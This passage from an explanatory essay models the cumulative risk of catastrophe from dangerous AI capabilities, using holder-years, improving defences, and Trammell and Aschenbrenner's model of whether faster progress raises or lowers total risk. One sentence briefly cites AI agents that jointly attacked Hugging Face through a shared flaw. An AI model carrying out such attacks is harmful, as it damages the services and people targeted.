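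If the five developers instead averaged their estimates and followed the result, the chance of publication would fall to about 1%, because independent errors tend to cancel. Bostrom and his colleagues therefore recommend that people in this position give weight to the group's judgement. But averaging won't correct a mistaken assumption that the developers share. And a group that lets any member block an action has the reverse problem, because its most pessimistic member can stop something useful.

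### Adding up holders and years

If each of N holders has the same yearly probability p of causing a catastrophe, and they act independently, the yearly risks add up across holders as well as across years. Over T years the total hazard is N × p × T, and the cumulative risk is

1 − exp(−N × p × T)

where exp(x) means e^x. The table uses p = 0.05% a year, or one chance in 2,000 for each holder. These are illustrations, not estimates, because nobody has measured p for any kind of AI.

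| Holders | Over 1 year | Over 5 years | Over 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.25% | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| 50 | 2.5% | 12% | 22% |
| 1,000 | 39% | 92% | 99% |

The cumulative risk depends only on the number of holders multiplied by the number of years, a product measured in holder-years. Five holders over fifty years carry the same risk as fifty holders over five years. At this value of p, the cumulative risk reaches 10% after about 200 holder-years, which a thousand holders accumulate in ten or eleven weeks.

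Estimates of nuclear risk help put p = 0.05% in context. Dividing the median expert's yearly risk of 0.25% by nine nuclear states gives about 0.028% for each, and the median superforecaster's 0.05% gives about 0.006%. Each AI holder in the illustration is therefore two to nine times as dangerous as a nuclear state. Even at the lower nuclear figures, the cumulative risk from a thousand holders over five years would be 75% or 24%, respectively. However, these figures are for governments that fear retaliation and for catastrophes that kill at least 10 million people. Most holders of AI have far less power to harm than a nuclear state, and some have less to lose.

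The formula also gives a rough estimate of how much slowing the spread would reduce the risk. Suppose a dangerous capability has five holders in the first year, 50 in each of the next two, and 1,000 in each of the last two. That makes 2,105 holder-years and a cumulative risk of 65%. If export controls or better security delayed the jump to 1,000 holders by one year, the total would be 1,155 holder-years and the risk would be 44%. This assumes that something ends the dangerous period after five years. Otherwise, the delay would only push most of the risk into the sixth year and later.

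### Unequal and connected holders

The first assumption is that all holders are equally dangerous. When they are not, the formula still works if p is the average, but the average can be misleading. Suppose 990 of 1,000 holders each have a yearly probability of 0.001% and the other ten each have 1%. The cumulative risk over five years is 42%, and those ten account for nine-tenths of the hazard. Without them, the risk is under 5%. Finding those ten would be much more useful than halving the number of holders, but a government that only counted holders would miss this.

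The average risk per holder may also change as the capability spreads. The first holders of dangerous AI are large companies with lawyers, security staff and a business to protect. Later holders include people who want the model because it has no safeguards, so the average could rise. It could instead fall, since most people who download a model are only curious or want it for ordinary work. The records of five companies are therefore weak evidence of how risky the next thousand holders will be.

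The second assumption is that holders fail independently. Copies of one AI model can share a flaw, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face together showed, and one set of instructions posted online could help many attackers. If all the holders' failures coincided, a thousand holders would be no more likely to cause a catastrophe than one, and the five-year risk would be 0.25% instead of 92%. Shared causes lower the chance of at least one catastrophe for a given p, but a catastrophe might then come from several holders together and be worse.

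The risk may also depend on a fact about the technology that nobody yet knows. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the AI can't cause a catastrophe at all, because some physical step is too hard, and a 50% chance that each holder's yearly risk is 0.1%. The average yearly risk per holder is still 0.05%, but the cumulative risk for a thousand holders over five years is just under 50%, since adding holders can't make an impossible attack succeed. For five holders, the uncertainty makes almost no difference. It therefore lowers the highest figures in the table much more than the lowest.

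Finally, the formula leaves out how holders react to one another. Companies and governments in a race may cut back on safety because they fear their rivals, and this danger would grow with the number of hostile pairs, which can rise faster than the number of holders. Other reactions lower the risk, because most holders of advanced AI will use it to defend themselves by finding security flaws or detecting attacks.

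### Defences that improve

This section has so far assumed that each holder's yearly probability of causing a catastrophe stays the same, which makes a catastrophe certain if the period lasts long enough. *The Probability of Nuclear War* (Avenhaus, Fichtner and colleagues, 1989) showed that if the yearly probability instead falls by the same percentage each year, the probability that a nuclear war ever happens stays below 1, however high the yearly probability starts.

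The reason is easy to see with numbers. Suppose the yearly risk from all holders together starts at 2% and falls by a fifth each year as defences improve. The yearly risks are 2%, 1.6%, 1.28% and so on. They form a geometric series with a finite sum, which is the starting risk h divided by the rate of decline d:

h / d = 2% / 20% = 10%

The probability that a catastrophe ever happens is then

1 − exp(−h / d) ≈ 10%

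At half the rate of decline, the figure would be 18%. Halving the rate of decline, d, has the same effect as doubling the initial risk, h, so how fast protection improves matters as much as how dangerous the period is at the start.

The reductions have to continue, however. Avenhaus and colleagues also showed that the probability of an eventual catastrophe goes to 1 if the percentage reduction itself shrinks at a constant rate. If the 2% risk falls by 20% in the first year, 10% in the second, 5% in the third and so on, it never gets below about 1.3% a year, and the chance of a catastrophe within a century is about 73%. A single large improvement isn't enough either. The experts surveyed by Williams and colleagues thought that six measures, including a secure communications network linking the leaders of all nuclear states, would together halve the risk of nuclear catastrophe. If the rate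 stayed at half its present level, the risk over a century would fall from about 22% to 12%, but the cumulative risk would keep growing after that. The median expert gave the network only a 15% chance of being adopted.

Growth in the number of holders offsets the gains from better defences. If the number of holders grows at rate g while each holder's risk falls at a faster rate d, the yearly risks add up to roughly h / (d − g), where h is the current yearly risk from all holders combined. With h at 2%, d at 20% a year and g at 10%, the eventual probability is 18%. If g is also 20%, the yearly risk stays at 2% and the sum grows without limit. The number of people holding a newly released open-weight model grows much faster than that at first, so the sum can stay small only if the growth soon levels off.

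Each new capability also starts a new series of yearly risks. Suppose that one appears every year with an initial risk of 2% a year, and that improving defences cut the risk from each by 20% a year. Each capability adds a total hazard of only 10% over its lifetime. But the risks from older and newer capabilities overlap, so the combined yearly risk rises to almost 9% after ten years and levels off near 10%, even though defences against every capability keep improving at the same rate.

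The adaptation buffer that Helen Toner described roughly halves the eventual probability in this model, from about 10% to 5%. If a capability stays with a few careful holders for three years while hospitals, software companies and laboratories improve their protection by 20% a year, the yearly risk when it spreads will be about 1% instead of 2%. The risk in each later year will also be about half what it would have been without the delay.

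### Haste or delay

A danger that adds up over time is a reason to get through the dangerous period quickly, but a step risk is not. The EA Forum's entry on the distinction concludes that whether to postpone a step depends on the particular risk, with no general presumption either way.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, turn the case for haste into a model. They are concerned only with existential catastrophes, which kill everyone or permanently reduce human welfare to about zero. In the simplest version, the hazard rate depends only on how advanced technology is. Technology always advances, and some levels are more dangerous than others. The total hazard H is then a sum over all the levels that the world passes through:

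H = sum of (hazard rate at a level × time spent at that level)

The probability of surviving forever is e^(−H), where H is the hazard rate summed over all future time. If progress speeds up through some range of levels, the world spends less time at each of them, so those levels add less to H while the others add the same amount as before. If H is infinite, catastrophe is certain in the long run, and a temporary acceleration doesn't change that. If progress stops completely while the hazard rate is above zero, the rate stays where it is and the probability of surviving forever is zero.

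In this model, faster progress can raise the risk in the near term while reducing the total risk. Suppose the world will reach a dangerous stretch in ten years, and that the stretch will last ten years with a hazard rate of 2% a year. The risk is then zero over the first ten years and 18% over twenty. If technology advances twice as fast, the dangerous stretch begins after five years and lasts five. The risk over the first ten years rises to 9.5%, but the risk over twenty years falls to 9.5% as well, because the danger has passed by year ten. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that someone who cares mainly about the near future could therefore have a better reason to slow progress than someone who cares about the distant future.

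The result depends on the hazard falling once technology is advanced enough. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think there are good reasons to believe that humanity is passing through a temporary "time of perils", but note that people have defended this important claim surprisingly little. The nuclear case is not encouraging. Technology has made warheads harder to set off by accident and warning systems more reliable, but after 81 years it hasn't provided a way to end the danger.

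The result can also reverse if safety policy follows the calendar instead of the technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which the hazard rate is technology multiplied by a policy factor that falls over time as 1/(1 + t)². If technology grows as the square root of (1 + t), H is 2, and the chance of surviving forever is about 14%. If technology grows faster, as (1 + t)^1.5, H is infinite and the chance is zero. Protection improves at the same pace in both cases, but in the second, technology grows too fast for H to stay finite. People who want AI developers to slow down have a similar worry, because they think safety research needs a certain number of years however fast AI advances.

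Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that good policy responds to technology. In the fuller model, a planner can give up part of society's consumption to reduce the hazard rate. As people get richer, they gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose from dying, so the planner spends a larger share on safety. The hazard rate may first rise with technology and then fall. The prospect of faster growth also justifies spending more on safety now, because it makes the future worth more. Under such a policy, acceleration tends to lower the total risk or leave it unchanged, even if the planner cares little about the distant future.

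The assumption of a single planner fits widely held AI worst. A single planner would weigh the loss to everyone, while each company in a race weighs mainly its own losses and gains. A planner also couldn't regulate thousands of people who already have a dangerous model on their own computers. If the holders won't change their behaviour as the technology advances, the example with the calendar is the better guide.

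Trammell and Aschenbrenner treat step risk separately, with a hazard rate that depends on the speed of progress raised to a power ζ (zeta). If ζ is 1, speed has no direct effect on the total risk. If ζ is above 1, making advances at the same time is more dangerous than making them one after another. The step hazard for a given set of advances is then proportional to the speed raised to the power ζ − 1, so if ζ is 2, doubling the speed doubles that hazard. The effect of speed on policy can still offset this, and they conclude that acceleration may raise or lower the total risk.

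When ζ is above 1, a slower climb through dangerous AI raises state risk but lowers step risk, and the number of holders determines which effect is larger. Suppose the climb would take ten years at the present speed, with a step hazard of 0.10, and that ζ is 2. Each holder again adds 0.05% of state risk a year. The table gives the cumulative risk for three lengths of the climb.

| Holders | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
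|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 19% | 12% | 9.5% |
| 50 | 28% | 30% | 42% |
| 1,000 | 93% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

With five holders, the step risk dominates and the slowest climb is safest. With 50, a climb of six to seven years is best, at about 27%. With a thousand, even the fastest climb in the table is nearly hopeless, and speed matters much less than reducing the number of holders or the danger from each. If ζ were 1, the fastest climb would be safest in every row.

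These figures assume that the number of holders stays fixed while the speed changes, but the speed affects the number of holders. If one developer slows down alone, its rivals catch up and the number of holders rises, so AI may advance slowly but with many holders. If all the leading developers slow down together, the number at the frontier may not change much, but models already released continue to spread. A pause before the dangerous capability exists avoids this because there are no dangerous models to spread yet.
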